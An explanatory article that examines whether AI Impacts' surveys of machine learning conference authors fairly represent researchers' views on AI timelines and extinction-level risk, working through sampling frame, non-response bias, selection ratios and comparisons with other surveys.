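# Do AI Impacts' surveys of conference authors represent expert opinion on AI? The dispute over who was asked and who answered

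## The surveys, the people invited and the results in dispute

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire for people who publish AI research. In its best-known result, the median respondent gives about a 5% chance that advanced AI will lead to an outcome as bad for humanity as extinction. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace leads both the project and the survey.

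The 5% figure has spread widely. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists articles that cited that year's results, including pieces in The Economist, Bloomberg, Vox and Politico. Another article on the list, by David Wallace-Wells in The New York Times, was titled "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a questionnaire, and critics doubt that this survey supports it.

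### What the respondents answered

The figure comes from a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point where unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median answer for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

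A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more. In 2023, 58% did so, and 38% gave at least 10%. Even so, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Opinion had been more spread out the year before. Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, while a quarter gave it no chance. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%.

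"Extremely bad" is vague, and in 2022 AI Impacts added two questions, one general and one about humans failing to control AI, that name human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 it added a version of the general question with a limit of 100 years. The 2023 medians were 5% for the general question, 10% for the control question and 5% for the version with the time limit. The 10% is odd because the general question already includes extinction through a failure of control, so that outcome cannot be more likely than the general one. However, different random groups answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggests that the mismatch could be noise.

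Even these wordings leave some doubt about what respondents had in mind. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace concedes that some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading shorthand for the result. It is safest to read the 5% as a probability of something comparable to extinction.

The other headline result is a forecast of when HLMI will be feasible, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance the years by which HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average passes 50%. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047. Because it comes from the averaged curve, it may differ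 from the date a typical respondent would name.

A separate group of respondents gets a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point where, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is about tasks, while FAOL is about occupations. The 2023 answers put FAOL at 2116, almost seventy years after HLMI, a surprisingly large gap for such similar questions. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, though the wording may be part of it. The FAOL date has also changed more between surveys than the HLMI date, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. People who quote a single ESPAI date for human-level AI have picked one of these two series, usually HLMI.

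### Four rounds

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two large machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023 it added the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR), and two conferences that cover a wider range of AI topics, AAAI and IJCAI. The 2016 recruitment figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), the paper on that round by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues.

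| Year | Venues | People contacted | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | Median for "extremely bad" outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | "top AI venues" | tens of thousands | 1,580 | – | – | – |

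The 2022 list included only some of the eligible authors, because AI Impacts randomly divided the people who had published at the two conferences in 2021 between its own survey and another team's. A random division reduces the number of respondents but should not bias the result. The HLMI date for 2022 is 2059 in the first reports and 2060 in the journal paper, but the difference doesn't affect anyone's argument.

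The fall in the forecast date for HLMI from 2060 to 2047 probably reflects a real change of mind among the sort of people who answer, rather than the addition of four venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions. The change followed an eventful year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

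The latest round is from 2024, and the dashes mark figures missing from the overview on AI Impacts' website. AI Impacts sums up the results there as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected dates have moved closer again. It also calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents. In a footnote to its FAQ, AI Impacts says it tried to reach tens of thousands of people in 2024. If that means 20,000 or more, fewer than 8% answered, about half the rate of 2023.

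The table shows 5% for all three rounds that have a figure, but a different team got a lower number from a similar group. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a similar but not identical question, and the 524 respondents gave the worst outcome a median probability of 2%, as Grace and colleagues report.

### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

AI Impacts has documented its 2023 survey more thoroughly than the others, and most of the dispute is about that survey. Several steps separate the whole field from the people who answered, and people drop out at each step for different reasons.

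A survey's target population is the group whose opinions the surveyors want to describe. For ESPAI, that group is not quite clear. The journal paper's title uses "AI authors", Grace's post on the 2022 results uses "ML researchers", and the project's website uses "AI researchers", each a larger group than the one before. The Wallace-Wells headline refers to an even broader group, the people who build AI.

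Nobody has a register of AI researchers, so surveyors work from a sampling frame, the list of people they invite. AI Impacts built its frame by collecting the names of everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found 20,066 email addresses, covering 92% of the names, so the full list must have had about 21,800 people.

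Coverage error arises when the sampling frame leaves out people who belong to the target population or includes people who do not. The 1,700 or so authors without a findable address are a small example. Whether there are larger ones depends on the target population. An engineer who trains large models at a company and never publishes is not on the list, while a student who was fifth author on a single paper gets the same invitation as the head of a laboratory. Neither is a problem if the target is people who publish at these venues, but both could be if it is people who understand where AI is going.

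Before the main mailing, the team ran a pilot. They put the addresses in random order and offered payment to the first 1,003 people and none to the next 1,003. More people replied when offered payment, so the team then offered everyone $50. Of the 20,066 messages, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses.

The response rate is the share of these 18,459 successfully contacted people who took the survey. AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, and 2,778 people did, or 15%. As a share of the original 21,800 names, that is nearer 13%. "Successfully contacted" is a generous description, since a message that does not bounce can still land in a spam folder or an inbox that nobody opens. It is unknown how many of the 18,459 read the invitation.

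Most of the people who didn't respond never saw the questions. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any (coincidentally the same figure as the response rate). With 2,778 respondents, this implies that about 3,270 people opened the survey and about 490 of them left without answering. Nobody opened it from the other 15,200 or so addresses. Anyone who read the invitation at those addresses learned that the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and paid $50, but the invitation didn't mention risk.

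In 2023, 95% of the 2,778 respondents finished the survey. Only 73% did in 2022 (536 of 738), so the low dropout rate in 2023 is no reassurance about the earlier round. Individual questions often have far fewer answers than the survey had respondents, mainly because AI Impacts assigns many questions to random subsets to keep the survey short, though some readers have suspected that people skipped the awkward ones. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, while 2,704 answered the question that produced the 5% figure.

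What critics fear from a low response rate is non-response bias, the difference between the respondents' answers and those that the whole frame would have given. For an average or a percentage it has a simple form. Let *r* be the response rate, *R* the result among respondents and *N* the result that non-respondents would have given. The whole frame would then have given *rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*, and so

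bias = *R* − [*rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*] = (1 − *r*) × (*R* − *N*).

Of the respondents, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If, for illustration, only 28% of the non-respondents would have done so, then with a response rate of 15% the figure for everyone invited would be 29.5%, which is 8.5 points below the published number. If the non-respondents would have answered just as the respondents did, there would be no bias at any response rate. A low response rate therefore biases the result only when the two groups differ, but nearly all of that difference then carries over into the published figure.

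Such a difference appears when people who hold one opinion are more likely to reply than the rest. The selection ratio is the first group's response rate divided by that of the rest. If 20% of the researchers who worry about AI answered and 10% of the others did, the ratio would be 2. One cannot work out the ratio from the overall response rate alone, because a rate of 15% could come from a ratio of 1 or of 5.

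### Three questions that tend to run together

Complaints about ESPAI often mix three doubts, and an answer to one of them is easily taken for an answer to all.

Whether the right people were invited depends on the sampling frame, not the response rate. Even if all 18,459 invitees had replied, the survey would describe only authors at six venues.

The people at about 15,700 working addresses did not respond, and they may have answered differently from those who did. The increase from 738 to 2,778 respondents reduced the random error in each result, but it would not have removed any bias toward one kind of respondent.

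Even a perfectly representative survey of AI researchers would not show whether they can forecast AI progress, because a whole profession can be wrong about the future of its subject. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting, and warn against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

Someone who uses the 5% only to judge whether worry about AI is common among its researchers needs good answers to two of the three questions, and can ignore the one about forecasting. Someone who treats the 5% as an estimate of the actual danger also needs the forecasting to be good.

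## Are conference authors the right people to ask?

Critics object that the invitation list excludes groups such as ethics researchers and company staff who don't publish, but includes people such as first-year students with a single paper.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, names two conferences missing from ESPAI: the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Mitchell calls them the "top AI venues" for AI and ethics. ESPAI asks a good deal about AI's effects on society, which people at FAccT and AIES study.

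Other critics object to the word "expert" in the survey's name because they doubt that 20,000 people are all experts, let alone experts on human extinction. Meeting this objection would require a shorter list, but Mitchell wants a longer one, so no single list could satisfy both.

### The case for a simple rule

AI Impacts defends its list mainly by saying that it used a fixed rule to choose people, which avoided "less transparent judgments of expertise". If surveyors choose the experts themselves, someone who already thinks AI is dangerous (or harmless) could easily pick people who agree. The team also didn't let the survey spread from colleague to colleague, since that would have favored whichever circle of researchers found it most interesting.

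AI Impacts had to choose which venues to draw authors from. It explains that most machine learning research appears at conferences, that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are widely seen as the best of these, and that JMLR is considered the top journal. It describes AAAI and IJCAI as "tier 1.5" venues. Because these choices are public, critics who disagree with them can say precisely who is missing, as Mitchell did.

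The survey is meant to measure what machine learning researchers think, so people who publish machine learning research are the right ones to ask. Only about one in ten respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, so the survey is a poor guide to what risk specialists think and a better guide to the views of the field at large. Readers could confuse the two groups because of the name "Expert Survey".

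### What the move from two venues to six showed

AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, which should have changed the answers if the choice of venues mattered a lot. Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with people who had published only at the new venues. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by 0.25 years. For FAOL the gap was 6.3 years, which is small for an event that respondents put 93 years away. The gap was less than 0.6 years for 35 of the 38 milestones compared.

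So it makes little difference which of these six venues an author comes from. But the six are similar. They all publish technical work, and 529 of the people who opened the survey had published at both an old venue and a new one. Agreement across these venues is weak evidence of what people who publish at FAccT think, or what engineers who don't publish think.

Answers can also differ between kinds of venue. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013, delegates to a conference on artificial general intelligence typically expected human-level AI earlier than the other respondents did. Comparing only ordinary AI conferences would not have revealed this difference.

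Critics seem to have overlooked another gap in the published comparison, which lists only dates and omits the question behind the 5% figure. The mean answer to that question fell between 2022 and 2023, but the totals don't show how much of the fall, if any, came from the new venues and how much from a year of news.

### How much could the missing people change?

Coverage error follows the same arithmetic as non-response bias. Let *m* be the missing people's share of the full target population, *C* the result among the people on the list, and *M* the result the missing people would have given. Then

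coverage error = *m* × (*C* − *M*).

Suppose that ethics researchers who are not on the list made up a tenth of the full population, and that not one of them would give an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance. The published 38% would then fall to about 34%. The median is sturdier still. Since 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, the missing group would have to exceed 13.5% of the population, with every member below 5%, before the median dropped under 5%. (This takes the respondents as typical of the people on the list, which is a separate dispute.)

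FAccT and AIES are far smaller than NeurIPS, and some of the people Mitchell has in mind are already on the list because they also publish at the big technical venues. Mitchell got an invitation too. So adding the two conferences would probably barely change the headline results, but it might improve the questionnaire if the team also asked those researchers which questions to include.

Staff who don't publish are a more serious gap, because nobody knows how many there are or what they think. The nearest evidence comes from company researchers who do publish. In the 2023 survey, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both industry and academia, and industry was slightly more hopeful about extremely good ones (12.75% against 10%). That is mildly reassuring, but researchers whose employers let them publish may differ from those whose employers don't. The gap may also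 be growing. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as "becoming rapidly privatised" at the time of its 2024 survey.

### Are the respondents too junior?

The complaint about first-year students matters only if junior people answer differently from senior ones. Grace and colleagues checked this with three measures of seniority. The figures below are the shares of each group that gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all participants.

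| Measure | Lowest bar | Middle bar | Highest bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |
| Start of PhD | by 2018: 58.8% | by 2013: 58.5% | by 2003: 54.7% |
| Years in current field | 5 or more: 54.4% | 10 or more: 51.4% | 20 or more: 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That seems right when seniority is measured by citations. People with 10,000 or more citations, who include some of the best-known researchers in the field, are within two points of the overall figure, and people with 1,000 or more are slightly above it. These results don't support the view that eminent researchers dismiss the risk and that the worry comes from students.

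The share of respondents who answered 5% or more falls with each step up in time in the field. At twenty years it is below half, so the median answer in that group is below 5%. The headline result would not hold for the most experienced respondents alone.

The table also understates the difference because its groups overlap. Someone with twenty years in the field also counts toward the ten-year group, the five-year group and the total. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If roughly half the respondents had five years or more, and 54.4% of them gave at least 5%, then about 61% of the newer half must have done so for the overall figure to be 57.8%. The gap between newcomers and twenty-year veterans is then about 13 points, rather than the 10 a quick reading of the table suggests.

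This pattern may not be reliable. The paper doesn't give the group sizes for these figures, and they are probably small. With 100 people in a group, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, as large as the whole drop from 57.8% to 48.0%, and the twenty-year group may well have fewer than 100. The share among people who started a PhD by 2003, at least twenty years before the survey, is also oddly high at 54.7%, nearly seven points above the share among people with twenty years in their current field. Noise could explain that gap, or the two measures could pick out different people.

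Long experience may go with somewhat less worry, but close to half of the most experienced respondents still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction. Even if the decline is real, experience could have caused it, or people who entered AI decades ago could have been different from the start.

Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on forecast dates for HLMI. However, they could have missed a fairly large effect of seniority, because individual forecasts vary enormously and they divided respondents into quarters of only 36 to 65 people. For comparison, two groups of 50 answering a yes-or-no question would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

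Larger groups did differ. The 624 respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. So the mix of people on the list can clearly matter, though where they studied seems to affect the predicted dates more than their citation counts do.

### Researchers found in other ways

Other surveys have polled different groups. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) poll its Fellows, who are usually chosen for ten years or more of important work. AI Impacts describes the poll in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 polled people who publish on computational linguistics, and in 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab asked computer science professors about AI. Grace and colleagues summarize the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

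O'Donovan and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys. They collected AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team invited a random 99,516 of them. They chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it. Their list also included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, so it covers some of the people missing from ESPAI.

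| Survey | People invited | Replies | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 68% think good outcomes likelier than bad; 38% give "extremely bad" at least 10% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | AAAI Fellows | 80 of 193 (41%) | 67.5% expect superintelligence in more than 25 years; 25% say never |
| NLP Metasurvey, 2022 | Computational linguistics authors | 327 of 6,323 (5%) | 36% find an AI catastrophe this century plausible |
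| Generation Lab, 2023 | Computer science professors | 216 | 72% are optimistic about where AI will end up |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 of 99,516 (4%) | 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry |

The response rates are less comparable than they look. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started their survey. The 4% figure comes from AI Impacts and matches the 4,260 people O'Donovan and colleagues kept in their analysis after dropping those who hadn't ticked "yes" on a consent form. ESPAI's 15% was calculated differently. Counting finished surveys as a share of all addresses gives 13% for ESPAI and 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues. ESPAI's rate is still much higher, perhaps because it paid participants and the other survey didn't.

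AI Impacts also complains that the other team's choice of survey population was "not transparent". That seems harsh, at least for the 2026 paper, in which the team names the website, the subject categories and the dates, and says it drew the invitations at random.

### Different people or different questions?

The results in the table look as if they conflict. Most of the conflict comes from what the surveyors asked.

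The clearest case is Etzioni's poll, which he presented as evidence that few experts see AI as a threat to humanity, although its only question was about when superintelligence would arrive. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the poll didn't ask about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was still worried. The Fellows' dates also fit with ESPAI's date for HLMI that year, which was 45 years away.

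Dafoe and Russell also cite Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. ESPAI respondents gave similar answers a decade later, in 2023, typically about 15% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". Of the comparisons with other lists, this one comes closest to asking different people the same question, and it counts against the idea that ESPAI's results depend on junior authors.

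A quarter of the Fellows said that superintelligence would never come. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, made a related complaint to Scientific American. He said that some ESPAI questions make respondents assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible might still put 5% on a terrible outcome if told to assume it will be built. But ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment doesn't require that assumption, and the median answer was also 5%.

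The NLP Metasurvey's 36% is close to ESPAI's 38% mostly by luck. The metasurvey asked whether it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. A respondent could agree while giving such a catastrophe a 2% chance, and a nuclear war need not end humanity. The comparison shows little more than that serious worry is common among language researchers too.

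Critics of ESPAI are most likely to quote the 3% found by O'Donovan and colleagues, but that figure comes from yet another question, which asked people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Alignment and control, a separate category, had 4.0%. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of fake news is nearly certain could easily write "fake news". The 3% is good evidence that few AI researchers worry most about extinction, but it doesn't measure how many think extinction has a real chance of happening.

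Surveys with more similar questions got more similar answers. ESPAI respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and the spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Disinformation was also among the top three harms that people chose from a list in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. Most ESPAI respondents and most of the professors the Generation Lab surveyed were hopeful overall. In the 2024 survey of arXiv authors, 54% saw more benefits than risks and 9% saw more risks than benefits, according to Tech Brew's (2025) report on an early version of the paper.

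Wording can also change the answers when the same group is surveyed. The gap between ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL dates is more than ten times as large as any difference between the old venues and the new ones. Wording may also explain why Zhang and colleagues got a lower figure for extremely bad outcomes from NeurIPS and ICML authors. A difference of a few points between surveys therefore doesn't prove that one of them sampled the wrong people.

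A proper test of Mitchell's objection would require sending ESPAI's questions, word for word, to authors at FAccT and AIES and to company staff who don't publish. None of these surveys sent them to either group.

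## Does a 15% response rate distort the results?

ESPAI's response rate is far too low by the standards of leading medical journals. Response rates should exceed 60% for JAMA and 65% for the BMJ, according to lilly, a commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Lilly was responding to Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on the 2023 results, and argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. Lilly added that nobody can rule this out when only 15% responded.

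Survey methodologists put less trust in such thresholds because the response rate alone doesn't show how much respondents and non-respondents differ. Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 studies in 2008 and found very little correlation between non-response rates and bias, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013). In *Issues Facing the Field* (2008), a group of survey researchers cited earlier work by Groves and others and called non-response rates "poor indicators" of error, although their field had long treated them as a sign of quality.

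The National Research Council's review cites a comparison of two surveys, one using the Pew Research Center's usual methods, with a 25% response rate, and a more thorough one with a 50% response rate. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 measures and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven. But survey results can be wrong when the subject affects who replies. Americans who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys than those who don't, so a survey with a low response rate usually overestimates how many people volunteer.

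Grace and colleagues reply to critics that 15% is normal for such a large survey. They cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, in which the median response rate of 199 surveys was 26% and the expected rate for more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. This is weak evidence, because the analysis is an industry white paper published twenty years before the survey. Lilly also doubted that other large surveys pay close to $50. Even if 15% is normal, the results could still be heavily biased.

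Among respondents, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If none of the non-respondents would have done so, the share among everyone invited is about 6%. If all of them would have, it is about 91%. This range requires no guess about how non-respondents would have answered, but *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of non-response in a 1980 American survey, explains that the method seldom helps because the range is too wide to be informative unless nearly everyone answers.

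### How much selection would it take?

A selection ratio gives a more useful range. Let *p* be the share of respondents who are worried, and let worried people be *k* times as likely to respond as the rest. Then

true share = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this formula to the published 38% and 57.8%. The results are illustrations, not AI Impacts' estimates, and each column uses its own threshold for "worried".

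| Selection ratio (*k*) | True share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | True share giving it at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (worried people respond less) | 48% | 67% |
| 1 (no selection) | 38% | 58% |
| 1.37 | 31% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 31% |

The median falls below 5% once the ratio exceeds about 1.37. A small difference in response rates would be enough, with about 17% of the people whose estimate is 5% or higher answering, compared with 13% of those with lower estimates.

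A modest difference in response rates between worried and unworried researchers could undo the claim that the typical researcher gives an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but only an extreme difference could undo the claim that many researchers do. If only a tenth of the people invited held that view, about 87% of them would have had to respond to produce the published result, roughly 12 times the 7% rate among everyone else.

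### Who stays away?

Margaret Mitchell, who ignored the invitation, told Scientific American that people who get less email or who strongly want their voices heard are more likely to reply, which would favor junior researchers. She was right about junior researchers, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But those who did respond were about as worried as the other respondents, so this imbalance should have little effect on the 5% result.

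Thomas Dietterich's refusal is more troubling because he objected to the survey's content. He read the questions, thought that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and declined. If many skeptics did the same, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole.

Only a limited number of skeptics could have quit after opening the survey. According to AI Impacts, the 490 or so people who opened it and answered nothing could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. For this group alone to pull the median below 5%, about 460 of them would have had to hold estimates below 5%. That seems unlikely, since some surely left because they were busy. Some skeptics also take part. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did so and later regretted it, complaining of "baseless speculation about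 human extinction".

In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take the survey. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of them wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to, such as calls to slow AI down or a shift of attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers can't represent the rest, but Grace takes the result as a hint that something like 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions. If so, and if the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the 38% would fall to about 35% and the median would stay at 5%.

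Grace adds that "I don't have time" may hide the same bias, because a more worried person might have found the time.

### The invitation and the payment

AI Impacts kept its invitation vague so that people wouldn't decide whether to take part based on their opinions. But the emails named some team members and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds, which had drawn a lot of press. A curious recipient could easily have worked out that the survey would ask about risk.

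Grace doubts recognition mattered much. In 2022 the team tried different logos and affiliations, including those of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organizations known for their concern about AI. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before later reminders. Grace admits this was not a careful experiment, because the team changed other parts of the email at the same time. The 2016 round is better evidence, because hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then and the median was already 5%.

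Payment should help too, since $50 gives people a reason to answer even if the subject bores them. The 2023 pilot confirmed that payment raises the response rate. The team could also have used the pilot to test for bias by comparing the answers of people who replied without payment with those of people who replied only after AI Impacts offered to pay.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

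In a forum discussion titled *2022 AI expert survey results*, a member of the survey team wrote that they had no data on selection bias for that round and no good idea of how to measure it. A reader suggested looking up the demographics of the people who hadn't answered.

In 2023, the team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information to determine each person's gender, region, PhD start year, citations and type of employer. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

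None of these gaps would change the headline result much. Respondents in industry and academia had the same median, 5%. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either sample. Even if no woman on the list would have given an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance, correcting the imbalance would lower the 38% by only about one point. Correcting the shortage of people in Asia would probably raise it, since respondents who took their first degree there gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions.

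However, the comparison covers only traits that someone can look up, and opinion about AI risk isn't one of them. In the volunteering example, volunteers answered surveys more readily than other people in the same demographic group, so adjusting for demographics could not remove the bias. Similarly, two academics of the same age, gender and citation count may differ in how much they worry about AI, and the more worried one may be more likely to open the email.

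### Did people skip the questions about extinction?

Only 655 people, under a quarter of all respondents, answered the 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, because AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions. Another 1,321 people answered the general version, and 661 answered the one about losing control of AI. In total, 2,637 people, or 95% of respondents, answered one of the versions, so few people skipped the question.

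People who saw an ordinary opinion question answered it 96% of the time on average. Even the most skipped one, about when AI could replace AI researchers, got answers from 90% of those who saw it. Everyone who saw the question behind the 5% figure answered it, but it was the only question they couldn't skip.

AI Impacts also calculated how much dropout and skipped questions could have skewed the 2023 results. If the least worried 5% of people quit early and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the later extinction question, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

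Grace also takes the low dropout rate as evidence about the people who never started the survey. If questions about extinction put many people off, some of those who started should have quit when they reached them. That is reasonable, but someone halfway through a 16-minute survey has more reason to continue than someone reading the invitation email has to start.

Dropout could have distorted the results more in 2022, when only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. Of those 559, 48% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. If none of the other 179 would have given that high a chance, the share among all respondents would have been about 36%. Nobody has shown that the 179 left because of the subject.

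### People who had barely thought about it

AI Impacts relies heavily on the answers of respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since such people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI risk. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

This is good evidence against the theory that committed activists produced the result. So is the small share of respondents with a particular interest in the subject, 10.3%. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, about 31% of the other respondents did too, and 53% of the others gave it at least a 5% chance.

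Both tests could miss a milder kind of selection. People who had thought little about the subject also chose to answer, and those with a vague unease about AI may have been more willing to answer than those who find the topic silly. A ratio of only 1.37 is enough to bring the median below 5%.

Comparing medians can also miss substantial differences of opinion between groups. About a fifth of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more but below 10%, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5%. Another EA Forum commenter, JoshuaBlake, guessed that many people wrote 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". With so many answers at one value, the share of people giving at least 10% could be anywhere from roughly 31% to nearly 50% without moving the median.

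Comparing them with the people who had thought most should help, but the published figures for the "extremely bad" question contradict each other. One table shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave an answer above 10%. Another gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, its median must be above 10%. The preprint has the same contradiction, so neither figure is safe to quote until the team corrects the error.

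### How large is the selection ratio likely to be?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to lilly under Grace's post, called a ratio of 3 "implausibly large" and said even 2 would be surprising. He saw no obvious reason why an email about AI progress would attract worried people so strongly. The largest demographic differences in response were only about 1.5 to 1.

Christiano also mentioned the "piranha problem", the idea that many separate factors can't all have large effects on the same behavior, because they would interfere with one another. Opinion about AI risk is one of many things that might affect whether someone answers an email. If it doubled the response rate, other attitudes would presumably have large effects too, and they couldn't all do so.

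This argument rests on general experience rather than measurement, but it is persuasive against a ratio of 3. It doesn't show that the exact median is right. Christiano guessed that a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5 in either direction. If worried people were overrepresented by a ratio of 1.5, that would be enough to put the median below 5%.

The direction of any bias is also uncertain. People who are excited about AI may enjoy a survey about its future as much as worried people do. When Grace asked why lilly thought most researchers were unconcerned, lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, a far smaller sample than ESPAI's and no more random.

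Christiano argued that non-response is less of a problem for comparisons between years. That is true if the same kinds of people respond each time, but a change in who responds can look like a change of opinion. If the selection ratio had been 1.5 times as high in 2022 as in 2023, that alone would explain the fall from 48% to 38% in the share giving at least a 10% chance.

### A smaller, better-paid sample

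Lilly proposed inviting about 4,000 people at random and paying each respondent $100. If the higher fee doubled the response rate to 30%, the payments would cost $120,000, compared with about $139,000 in 2023, when 2,778 respondents were paid $50 each. Christiano agreed that this could be a good way to measure non-response bias. Grace replied that the team had already tried $100, apparently in the 2022 round, and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found that hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant.

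AI Impacts partly accepts the idea in the later FAQ. Grace lists non-response bias among the survey's main limitations and says the team could pay some respondents "much more than $50" and estimate the effect.

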